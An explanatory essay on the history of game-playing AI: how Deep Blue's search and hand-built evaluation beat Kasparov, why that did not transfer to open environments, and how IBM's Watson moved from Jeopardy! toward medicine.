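# From Deep Blue to general intelligence: why winning at games is not the same as adapting to the real world

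## Why chess was taken as a test of intelligence, and what a game leaves out

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence for. Most of its famous successes are specialised systems, built or trained for one task or a narrow family of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to learn a wide range of new tasks about as efficiently as a person can. For decades, many researchers expected work on specialised systems, above all on chess, to lead towards general intelligence. On 11 May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). But Deep Blue could only play chess, and it did not lead to general intelligence.

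### The choice of chess

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first published article on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance. He wanted to use it as a "wedge" for attacking harder problems, and he listed eight kinds of machine that he thought possible in the immediate future. These included machines that would design electrical filters, route telephone calls according to circumstances, translate between languages, and orchestrate a melody.

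Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. Three are mostly about convenience: the rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and a board of separate squares and pieces suits a digital computer. The remaining reason is that people generally believe good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by the word. Only this reason connects chess with intelligence, and it rests on what *people* need to play well.

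Shannon's design shows how little else a machine might need. Chess involves no chance after the players have drawn for colours, and both of them see everything, so in principle a computer could follow every line of play to its end and work backwards to a perfect move. In practice a typical position offers about 30 legal moves. A move and a reply give roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. At one variation per microsecond, Shannon calculated, the first move would take more than 10^90 years. He therefore proposed to look only a few moves ahead and to estimate the positions found there with an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a number for how good it is. His illustrative version adds up White's advantages over Black, feature by feature:

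value of a position = Σ vᵢ(wᵢ − bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are White's and Black's counts of some feature, and vᵢ is the number of points Shannon gave it. A pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5, a queen 9 and a king 200, which puts checkmate above everything else. Each available legal move adds a tenth of a point, and a pawn loses half a point for each of three kinds of weakness. The computer uses a procedure called minimax, which finds Black's lowest-scoring reply to each White move and picks the move for which that score is highest. In Shannon's small example, three White moves score +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first. The procedure's only chess knowledge is in the rules and the formula, both written by a person.

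In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written a chess program themselves, took efforts to program the game as an indication of progress in understanding and building intelligent mechanisms. Herbert Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, but it took forty. The historian Nathan Ensmenger quotes a larger claim of Simon's, that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), a symposium paper written in answer to Shannon, states the premise behind such hopes, which is that if a person and a machine are to play the same game, the concepts that guide them must have "a certain equivalence".

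Researchers also had more mundane reasons for choosing chess. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, points out that other games, such as checkers and Go, also had clear rules and objectives. But chess had a standard notation, a huge archive of recorded games, and prestige. Go had few players outside Asia, and Ensmenger thinks choosing it might have sent the research in a very different direction.

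The title of his paper refers to the idea, which the computer scientist John McCarthy made popular, that chess is the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credits the phrase to the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to fend off physicists who wanted their computer time back. Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a geneticist can breed a generation of flies in two weeks and keep thousands in a bottle. On this view, the flies matter mainly for what one learns from them.

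By that standard, computer chess disappointed McCarthy. His *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published within weeks of Deep Blue's victory, compares it to a genetics that had concentrated since 1910 on breeding racing flies, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies. He had particular losses in mind. Early programs, like people, examined only the promising moves, but around 1969 programmers largely gave this up because faster computers could try everything and the discarded move was sometimes the good one. People also divide a position into parts and think about each part separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought people would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, while existing programs could no longer search deeply. He didn't test this, but the example is a good one because the rules hardly change and the programs' method still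 fails.

Ensmenger similarly concludes that minimax crowded out other lines of research and yielded little theory. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, is more favourable. It describes the pairing of search with evaluation, in use since the 1950s, as one root of later and somewhat more general methods. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. McCarthy objected to the race to win tournaments, but he praised researchers who had used chess to study how people compare positions.

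### What the game supplies

Kasparov, in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, calls chess a closed system. A closed system has fixed rules, a known set of possible actions and a clear score. In an open environment, such as a kitchen where someone is clearing the table after a meal, nobody can list the relevant objects, actions and goals in advance.

A chess player chooses from a complete list of legal moves, which a short program can print. No one can write a complete list of actions for clearing a table, where a person might lift a plate, stack three, slide the vase aside, wipe around a laptop or ask whose letter that is. It isn't even settled what counts as one action, since the next could be a change of grip or a trip to the sink.

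The chess player also knows the rules and sees the whole position. Shannon needed five items to describe a position: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. The rules guarantee that nothing else in the room matters. In the kitchen, however, the pan may still be hot, and no rule determines whether a scrap of paper is rubbish or a receipt that somebody wants to keep.

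Because the rules of chess are complete, a computer can use them to build an exact simulator, a program that computes the results of an action without carrying it out in the world. Moving a bishop in the computer's memory produces the same position as moving it on the board, and the simulation is still exact twenty moves later. Minimax depends on this exactness. A physics program can estimate whether a stack of greasy plates will slide, but its errors grow with each simulated step.

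In chess, both players also accept that checkmate decides the game. Whether a table has been cleared properly depends on the people who use it, and they may disagree. A robot that swept everything into the bin would leave the table clear without satisfying them. After losing at chess, a computer can simply start again, millions of times if it is fast enough. A robot that breaks a bowl can't undo the damage, and even after a harmless failure somebody has to lay the table again before the next attempt.

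Finally, the rules of chess stay the same, while a household changes. The family buys a dishwasher, or a toddler learns to reach the knives. Households also differ from each other, and the neighbors keep their cups in a different cupboard. McCarthy noted that chess is also simpler because players take turns, while in ordinary life people act at the same time. Someone may pick up a glass that another person is already reaching for.

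Openness is a matter of degree, since backgammon adds chance and many card games hide information. People can also define a narrow task within the open world and automate it. MYCIN, a medical program that McCarthy discussed, was proficient at diagnosing bacterial infections, although it contained no account of what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital is. It could not even be told that yesterday's patient with the same symptoms had died. McCarthy still thought that such programs were a useful technology. For someone who wants only a narrow task done, a high score on that task is the right measure of success.

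### Skill and the acquisition of skill

AI has mostly advanced by "tackling one task after another", as Newell (1983) observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*. Those tasks share the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as recognising things, representing them and acquiring knowledge. Work on chess was a bet that a hard enough task would require all these functions.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the clearest account of why chess fell short as a test of intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and calls only the second intelligence. He defines it relative to a range of tasks and corrects for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system has before it starts, including whatever its designers built in. Experience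 is the practice or data it gets. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much the situations in the test differ from those in practice. If two systems have the same priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

The corrections are needed because designers can give a system skill by writing the solution in by hand or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table that stores situations with suitable actions and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the nearest old one. Given unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game without becoming any better at handling situations unlike the examples. He cites OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. Once the public could play against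 it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. It had also played only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

A person's skill at chess is fair evidence of general ability. No one is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also be useful for other things. A program can play well by using shortcuts that no human player could use. Chollet concludes that general abilities are enough to learn chess, but that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general".

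Some readers will see this as moving the goalposts. Pamela McCorduck described how, each time a computer did something new, critics said that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the critics were right for a reason they seldom gave: the intelligence on display was that of the engineers, and people mistook the product of the engineers' thinking for the process. This is persuasive about Deep Blue but less conclusive as a general argument, since a definition cannot settle what a machine will be able to do, and Chollet does not offer his as the only valid one. He does show that skill alone proves little. Whether the method behind a skill is general has to be tested by experiment, and he allowed that methods descended from the neural networks of 2019 might generalise more strongly than he thought those networks did.

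### Models, agents and harnesses

In Chollet's scheme, a learning system produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can do at one moment, and the test applies to that program. Much of today's AI has the same division between learning and use. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights to reduce errors or raise a score. During use, the weights normally stay as training left them, and engineers call them frozen. A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It produces text by making such predictions one after another.

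An agent is a system that chooses actions step by step and sees their results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that the system plan towards goals and operate with little or no human oversight. A harness is the software that makes a language model an agent by passing it observations, carrying out its actions and managing its notes. *SIA* (2026) uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than the model's output, from the standing instructions at the start of each request to the routines that run tools.

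An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can matter a good deal. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports trials on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the models have never seen, in which average scores differed between harnesses even though the model was the same. Harnesses with higher average scores also had higher average costs, so extra computation may explain part of the gain, although getting further in a game can itself raise the cost.

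### Three things that might transfer

Transfer means using something built or learned for one task on a new task. The word covers three different things, and much of the argument about games comes from confusing them.

The finished program may transfer to a new setting. For example, a robot that has learned to clear the table in one kitchen may or may not be able to clear the table next door without any changes to its program.

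The training method may transfer to a new setting even if the program does not. The engineers collect examples in the second kitchen, run the same training procedure again and obtain new weights. How impressive this is depends on what they had to supply afresh. A method that needs a complete rulebook, an exact simulator and millions of restarts will transfer easily from one board game to another, but not beyond board games.

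The builders' know-how may transfer instead, so that the same team makes a laundry robot sooner than it otherwise would have. Shannon had this kind of transfer in mind when he described computer chess as a wedge for attacking other problems. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, but this does not refute him, because he never supposed that a chess program would route telephone calls. Chollet makes the broader complaint that neither the machine nor the knowledge gained in building it generalised beyond similar board games.

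The system itself has met something new and dealt with it unaided only in the first case, and even there a designer may have done the adapting in advance. Chollet therefore proposes counting a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developers have encountered it before. With language models, it is harder to separate what the system did from what its developers did. A single model with frozen weights can attempt many tasks from written instructions, which looks like very wide transfer of a finished program. But if an engineer has written a special harness for one of those tasks, some of what carried over was the engineer's know-how.

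## Deep Blue: how a chess machine won and why it could do nothing else

Deep Blue was the last in a line of chess machines that Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and other graduate students began at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. IBM hired part of the group in 1989. Their machine lost its first match against Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the second 3½–2½ in May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three members of the team, describes the winning version in enough detail to show why it played so well and why it had no other use.

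### How to skip most of the tree

Deep Blue used minimax, the procedure in Shannon's design, which assumes Black will answer each move with the reply that scores worst for White. Alpha-beta search finds the same move as minimax while examining far fewer positions. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, counts alpha-beta among the ideas from the 1950s that form the core of all chess programs.

Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The computer scores the resulting positions from White's point of view, one row at a time:

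| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | 3 |
| B | +1 | skipped | skipped | at most 1 |
| C | +6 | +2 | skipped | at most 2 |

After move A, Black would choose the reply worth 3, so White can be sure of 3. The first reply to B is worth only 1. Black may have an even stronger reply, but B is already worse than A, so the computer drops B without scoring the other two replies. The first reply to C doesn't rule it out, but the second does. The computer has scored six positions instead of nine, and A is still certain to be the best move. The method is named after two numbers that the computer updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White has already secured, here 3, and beta is the matching limit for Black.

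The order in which alpha-beta tries moves affects how many positions it must examine. If the reply worth 2 had come first in the last row, five positions would have been enough, which is the minimum for this tree. With b moves in every position and a search two half-moves deep (one turn for each player), the minimum is 2b − 1 positions, compared with b² for plain minimax. The same saving recurs at every second half-move of a deeper search, so for an even depth d the minimum is 2b^(d/2) − 1, compared with b^d. Alpha-beta comes near that minimum only if it usually tries the best move first, so Deep Blue's chips generated captures before other moves, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

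### One master, 29 workers and 480 chips

The hardware had three layers. A master processor searched the first few half-moves from the position on the board and handed the positions it reached to 29 worker processors. The workers searched a little further and passed their own positions to the chess chips, which usually searched the last four or five half-moves. There were 480 chips, 16 for each processor, including the master. Every chip contained an 8-by-8 array of circuits, "effectively a silicon chessboard", that computed all possible moves at once. After the last half-move, a chip kept following captures and some checks until the position settled, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of queens is worthless.

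One chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all the chips at full speed would have searched about a billion. In the 1997 match, the system averaged 126 million a second in searches longer than a minute. Campbell and colleagues identify the bottleneck as the master, which had to supply everything else with work. They estimate that a three-minute search, about the time a player has for each move, reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 half-moves. "Full-width" means the search covered every line to that depth except those that alpha-beta could safely skip.

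The philosopher Tim van Gelder puts the typical number of legal moves in a position at about 35 in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997). At that number, plain minimax to a depth of 12.2 would need 35^12.2, or about 7 × 10^18 positions, which would take some 1,700 years at Deep Blue's 126 million a second. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering needs at least 35^6.1, or about 2.6 billion, and nearer 5 billion with the factor of two in the formula above. Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes (126 million × 180), several times the minimum. Imperfect ordering used up some of the surplus, and the engineers used much of the rest to follow selected lines further.

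The engineers learned the value of deeper search when Deep Thought, an earlier machine in the series, lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who they could see had looked significantly deeper. Deep Blue used a system of credits to decide which lines to extend. A move that is much better than all its alternatives, such as the only escape from check, earns credit for the side that makes it. The credit builds up along a line of play, in fractions of a half-move, and once a side has more than 2, the search goes deeper. A credit of 2.5 adds one half-move and 3.25 adds two. Without the threshold, every isolated forced move would trigger an extension and the search would explode. When the team tried a single-processor version on two positions from the 1997 match, a search with a nominal depth of 12 reached an estimated 29 to 40 half-moves along some lines. The extensions reduced the depth of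 the full-width search by about two half-moves.

These calculations don't apply to a robot clearing a kitchen table. The 35 is the number of legal moves and the exponent is the number of steps, but neither can be counted in a kitchen, because no rule defines a single action. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether 23 billion positions would be enough. An engineer can list the permitted actions and do the calculation for that list, but the result won't account for useful actions the engineer left out.

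Alpha-beta search abandons a move after finding one bad reply, which makes sense only if the computer can trust its score for that reply and the opponent would choose it. A robot in a kitchen can't rely on either condition, because its predictions are inexact and the people around it aren't trying to minimise its score.

### What a rook is worth

A chip used an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each line of moves. The function recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and essentially added the values up. Software could change the values but could not add a new pattern to a finished chip.

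One group of patterns concerned rooks, which move in straight lines, and files, which are the eight columns of the board. A rook is more useful on a file without pawns in its way. For each file, the chip determined five things and used them to look up an entry in a table:

| What the chip determined about the file | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Whether an enemy pawn stands on it | 2 |
| How well the enemy guards that pawn or, if there is none, the far end of the file | 4 |
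| Whether one of the side's own pawns stands on it | 2 |
| How many of the side's rooks on it are not behind its own pawns (none, one or two) | 3 |
| How close the file is to the centre | 4 |

Each colour's table had 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries. Each entry contained a basic value for the formation and two settings for its effect on the enemy king's safety. If the file ran next to that king, the chip multiplied the basic value by a number between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the two kings had castled on the same side of the board. It then scaled the overall king-safety score by the amount of material left, so the score counted for almost nothing in an endgame.

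All 192 entries in the table presuppose pawns, files and kings. Checkers uses the same board, but it has no rooks and no king to attack in the chess sense, so the table is useless there. The other tables had titles such as "pawn storm", "trapped bishop" and "passed pawns". Minimax and alpha-beta would work for checkers if an engineer supplied the rules and a new evaluation function, but the finished machine could not switch to another board game because its chess rules and patterns were built into its chips.

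### Who did the adapting

People greatly improved Deep Blue in the 15 months between its two matches. Hsu designed a new chip, the number of chips rose from 216 to 480, and the evaluation function grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. The team thought the search was already good enough, so it spent most of the time designing, testing and tuning the evaluation. Team members created or set the large majority of features and weights by hand. Many of the new features addressed specific problems in the 1996 games or in practice games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0.

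A New York Times article, *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), describes how Benjamin played position after position against the machine and filled notebooks with its weaknesses. He noticed that whenever Deep Blue could open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns, it did so too early. He thought it should give the rook some credit for standing on the file before the file was open. Joe Hoane, a programmer on the team, had the job of turning such remarks into code. The published description of the rook tables contains what looks like the result. If a pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the chip treats it as half transparent and gives a rook behind it about half the value of an unblocked file. Campbell and colleagues say that this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Kasparov lost.

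Kasparov told the newspaper that he couldn't explain what he had met, and he suspected human interference. People had contributed a great deal to Deep Blue's play, but much of that work had gone into its chip months earlier.

The engineers also tried to make the machine use past games more flexibly. They adapted Flash, a program that finds similarities in genetic patterns, hoping it would match a new position to one from a grandmaster's game and apply the same reasoning. They gave up because a difference on one square can change everything about a position, and they found no workable definition of similarity. This failure matters more for general intelligence than most of the successes do, because recognising that a new situation resembles an old one is a large part of adapting to it.

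Automatic methods had a small role in the evaluation. One tool varied the weights of selected features and flagged any weights that never settled on a value, which the engineers examined by hand. Another trained the weights for the pawns that shelter a king and indicated that the hand-set values were too low, so the team raised them. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalled that machine learning for games was still too primitive to help much.

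Deep Blue chose its first moves from an opening book of about 4,000 positions with recommended moves. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled the book by hand, and the machine checked each position overnight. None of the lines they had prepared for Kasparov came up in the 1997 match. Outside the book, Deep Blue drew on 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave a move a bonus of up to half a pawn, depending on how often, how recently and how successfully strong players had chosen it. This was the closest the machine came to learning from experience, but the experience was that of other players, and the engineers had written the formula that summarised it.

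In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) disagreed about how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from chess knowledge. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation, and he thought Kasparov had prepared badly. Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata estimated that, after alpha-beta and the selective methods had reduced the search, each extra half-move multiplied it by only four or five. At 4.5, doubling the speed deepens the search by log 2 / log 4.5, or about 0.46 half-moves. They thought this was far too little to explain a change in style that Kasparov and every grandmaster watching had remarked on, so they gave most of the credit to added knowledge.

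Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, offered some informal support. He reported that Fritz, a chess program roughly a thousand times less powerful, found 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute and most of the others in six to eight hours. It never found the rest, perhaps 1 percent. The match itself is weak evidence about playing strength, because Deep Blue won the six games by only one point and Campbell had thought a draw the most likely result. On either account, though, the gain came from the engineers and their advisers. If the rules of chess had changed the following week, they would have had to adapt the machine again.

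### The verdicts of 1997

IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf thought this was wrong and bad for the field. IBM seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought, whereas searching with an evaluation function was among the oldest techniques in AI. He suspected that IBM was avoiding the label because it had acquired a poor reputation.

Many commentators said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly" through millions of sequences without understanding any of them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent but thought this was a bad reason. He argued that any explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron is intelligent. People cannot observe most of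 their own steps. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others from memory. The grandmaster would notice only that the right one came to mind. A computer doing the same thing would produce a record of 10,000 comparisons, and critics would call it blind, although the results were the same.

McDermott called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent because its abilities were so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or pick one up, and it couldn't talk about the game it had just won.

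Critics might say they would not take his argument further than he did, because it shows only that simple steps *can* add up to intelligence.

Deep Blue could play only chess because of what its engineers had added to the search: the move generator, the 8,000 patterns and the opening book. The search method itself, alpha-beta, suits any two-player game with complete rules and opposed interests.

Van Gelder concluded that Deep Blue had real intelligence in chess and none in any other domain. He rejected both the alarmist view that it was the first of an army of superhuman intellects and the deflationist view that it was an overgrown cash register. Against the deflationists, he pointed out that the number of possible lines of play grows too quickly for search alone, so a machine that plays well must use knowledge to ignore most of them. To explain why Deep Blue's intelligence was limited to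 chess, he distinguished formal intelligence, which is enough for closed systems such as chess, from common sense, which open environments require. For example, the right answer to "How are you doing?" depends on who is asking, in what tone, and where.

The distinction explains why Deep Blue couldn't do the weekly shopping, which was one of his examples, but not why it couldn't play checkers, which is as formal as chess. Deep Blue had two separate limitations. It couldn't take up a new set of rules, and everyday life doesn't have rules of the kind it needed. Twenty years later, AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games by playing against itself, overcame the first limitation but not the second.

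Van Gelder also expected that computers would hold conversations only after researchers understood much better what an ordinary person knows and how that knowledge is organised. He was right that chess was the easier problem, but wrong that this understanding had to come first. Language models learned to converse by predicting text, without such a theory.

That summer, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a workshop on the match. One of the papers was "Deep Blue Is Still an Infant", by Robert Levinson and Jeff Wilkinson of the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to UCSC's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist*, they wanted a program that could manage its computing resources, assess its errors, generalise from its experience and communicate about its progress, independently of its builders. They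 also wanted "meta-reasoning", the ability to study itself and modify its decisions as a result. Levinson believed that with these abilities Deep Blue could have excelled at many other complex tasks.

Managing time is one of the easier demands, and Deep Blue did it in a limited way. It had a target time for each move, and if the score of its best move suddenly dropped, it could keep searching for up to about a third of its remaining time. This was a fixed rule and did not widen the range of tasks the machine could do. Generalising from experience is harder, and Deep Blue had nothing like it except the statistics on grandmaster games.

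Levinson's group built a program, Morph, that learned chess from lists of legal moves and a partner who revealed only whether it had won or lost. Early versions occasionally beat novice tournament players and then stopped improving. In 1997 Morph was far weaker than Deep Blue, which experts had adjusted by hand, and this helps explain why IBM's engineers relied on hand adjustment. Morph also provides no evidence that learning chess makes a system better at anything else, and Levinson's hope for other complex tasks remained a conjecture.

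At the same workshop, Dennis DeCoste's *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* doubted that brute force would be enough to beat Kasparov, because the benefit of searching deeper seemed to shrink at around ten half-moves. Levinson also expected Kasparov to win, and McDermott had told his students in 1996 that computers were many years away from challenging the best players. All three underestimated the machine. But DeCoste also argued that if a mostly brute-force method can succeed at chess, then chess may not be complex enough to require more general techniques, and Deep Blue's win strengthened that argument. He valued Deep Blue as a baseline that more elaborate methods would have to beat to be worth using.

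### What IBM kept

IBM turned down Kasparov's request for another match, and the machine went to the Smithsonian. Campbell said the team had achieved its goal and it was time to move on to other research. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company built on the experience by founding a Deep Computing Institute in 1999, and the technology went on to help with financial modelling, data mining and drug development. This is IBM's description of its own legacy, and it names no specific drug or financial model. Knowledge of how to divide a large calculation among many processors could plausibly have been reused in these fields, but the chess chips and their 8,000 patterns could hardly have been.

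Campbell took a different lesson from the project, which was that a complex problem can have more than one good approach. People rely on recognising patterns and machines on searching, and he thought combining the two was often better than using either alone. IBM's next famous contest was the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. No programmer could list the legal answers in advance, and IBM's engineers built a system that learned from large amounts of text.

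## Watson: from a quiz show to cancer wards

In 2011, IBM's computer system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two *Jeopardy!* champions. On the show, three contestants hear clues on anything from science to puns about ballet. The first to press a buzzer may answer, and gains the clue's value if right or loses it if wrong. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that IBM wanted a challenge that rivaled Deep Blue's but was more relevant to its business, which included helping companies find answers in their own documents.

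In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer required, such as "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample. Watson could answer fewer than 2 percent of clues just by looking up the answer in a database. The quiz was still a closed environment in other ways, because the show's writers had settled the right answer to each clue in advance and the engineers could train the system on thousands of old clues with known answers.

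### One clue, step by step

Watson begins by analyzing the clue. Several programs work out its grammar and look for its focus, the word that the answer would replace. In one of the team's examples, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "he", which reveals little about the answer. About 12 percent of clues contain no word that names the type of answer.

Watson then searches a store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. The engineers had filled this store in advance, partly with passages from the web, because the challenge didn't allow a live internet connection. The search yields several hundred candidate answers. The engineers tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. Later steps can't recover a right answer that the search misses.

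A quick filter reduces the candidates to about 100. For each of these, Watson searches again, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. When the candidate is "Nixon," it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 components then score the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving rarer words more weight. Another looks for long matching sequences, such as the date. "Ford" scores almost as well as "Nixon" on both, since the passage contains both names. A third component compares who did what to whom. The correct answer is the person who received the pardon, which in the passage is Nixon, so Ford gets a lower score. Other components check places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two most likely answers were Thoreau and Cervantes, and the date check ruled out Thoreau,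 who was born in 1817.

Finally, Watson merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines all the scores into a single confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Deep Blue's engineers had set most of their weights by hand, but Watson's engineers ran the system on clues with known answers and used a learning algorithm to set how much it relied on each component for each type of question. Whether Watson buzzes depends on its confidence and the state of the game. An early version took two hours per clue on one processor, and the team cut this to three to five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

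### What confidence is worth

Ferrucci and colleagues define precision as the share of *attempted* clues that a system answers correctly. A system that attempts all of 100 clues and gets 40 right has a precision of 40 percent. If its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and it attempts only the 50 clues with the highest scores, it still gets all 40 right and its precision rises to 80 percent. If the scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, those 50 clues would include only about 20 right answers, and precision would stay at about 40 percent.

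If every clue is worth one point, the system with perfect confidence scores loses 20 points by attempting every clue (40 − 60) and gains 30 by attempting only the half with the highest scores (40 − 10), even though it has the same facts in both cases.

More generally, an attempt pays off on average when

p > loss / (gain + loss)

where p is the probability that the answer is right. In *Jeopardy!* the gain and the loss are usually equal, so the threshold is one half, before any tactical considerations. Medicine has no such fixed stakes. An 80 percent chance was enough for Watson to risk money on, as Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) pointed out, but a diagnosis with that probability leaves a one in five chance that the patient has something else. If a wrong diagnosis did 19 times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would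 be 95 percent, but nobody can look up the true ratio. The medical version of Watson therefore listed the possible answers with their probabilities.

By 2010, Watson could attempt 70 percent of clues and get about 85 percent of those right. Past winners had typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues in a game and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. The comparison favors Watson, because the winners could answer only when they beat two rivals to the buzzer, while the team tested Watson without rivals.

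IBM and the show's producers left out clues that needed pictures or sound, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber, and clues that needed special instructions from the host. In one example of the second kind, the host explains that contestants will get a word made of two postal abbreviations and must name the states. For "Vain", the answer is Virginia and Indiana (VA and IN). Clues with special instructions are the closest the show comes to testing adaptation, because contestants have to apply a rule they have just heard.

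### From one set of questions to another

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It ranked among the top five or so in the question-answering tests of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs public evaluations of search technology. PIQUANT answered about 33 percent of the TREC questions correctly. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13 percent of 500 clues right. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, fell from 45 percent on TREC to below 15 percent on *Jeopardy!*

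The documents PIQUANT searched contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, so missing information can't explain its low score. TREC questions had a much simpler form than the clues, and competitors had a week to answer 500 of them.

Ferrucci and colleagues caution that they put little effort into tuning either system and that more tuning would clearly have helped. The scores therefore show that the finished programs transferred badly, but not how well they might have done after years of work. The team then spent many months adding published algorithms to the same general design, with no significant improvement. After that, it replaced nearly everything and built DeepQA, the design behind Watson.

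With Carnegie Mellon, the team also tested transfer in the opposite direction:

| System | TREC questions | *Jeopardy!* clues |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | about 33% | 13% |
| OpenEphyra | 45% | below 15% |
| DeepQA in 2008, built for *Jeopardy!* | about 35% | above 50% |
| The same system after adaptation to TREC | above 60% | not reported |

The adaptation took a few weeks. Engineers added components from the two older systems and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent after it. The rise from 35 to 51 percent without adaptation suggests that some of the work on *Jeopardy!* carried over. The rest of the gain depended on engineers who knew what to add and on a new set of questions with known answers. The questions in both tasks also mostly had short factual answers.

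### Adapting Watson to medicine

"Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!" (2013) describes IBM's first medical version of Watson. Someone who helped train Watson in medicine listed the three kinds of change it needed in slides on the website of NIST, the American standards institute. The team added medical textbooks, journals and guidelines to the store of documents, retrained the system's weights on medical questions with known answers, and wrote new components to handle medical language.

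Many of the training questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition run by the American College of Physicians. They look a lot like quiz clues. In one, contestants had to name APC as the gene whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease.

Patient records were much harder to use. The team examined the widely praised electronic records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found that nobody could search them for a word such as "rash". Doctors pasted the same test results into note after note and used inconsistent abbreviations. They also added to a patient's list of problems without deleting old entries, so some lists contained contradictions.

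Watson had trouble even with a tidy description of a patient. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys and a low level of haemoglobin in her blood. She probably lacks erythropoietin, a hormone from the kidneys that prevents anaemia. The answer to a quiz question is usually in a single document, but here the system has to combine facts from several documents and apply them to one person. Watson treated the whole description as one long clue, so irrelevant details could lower the right answer's score.

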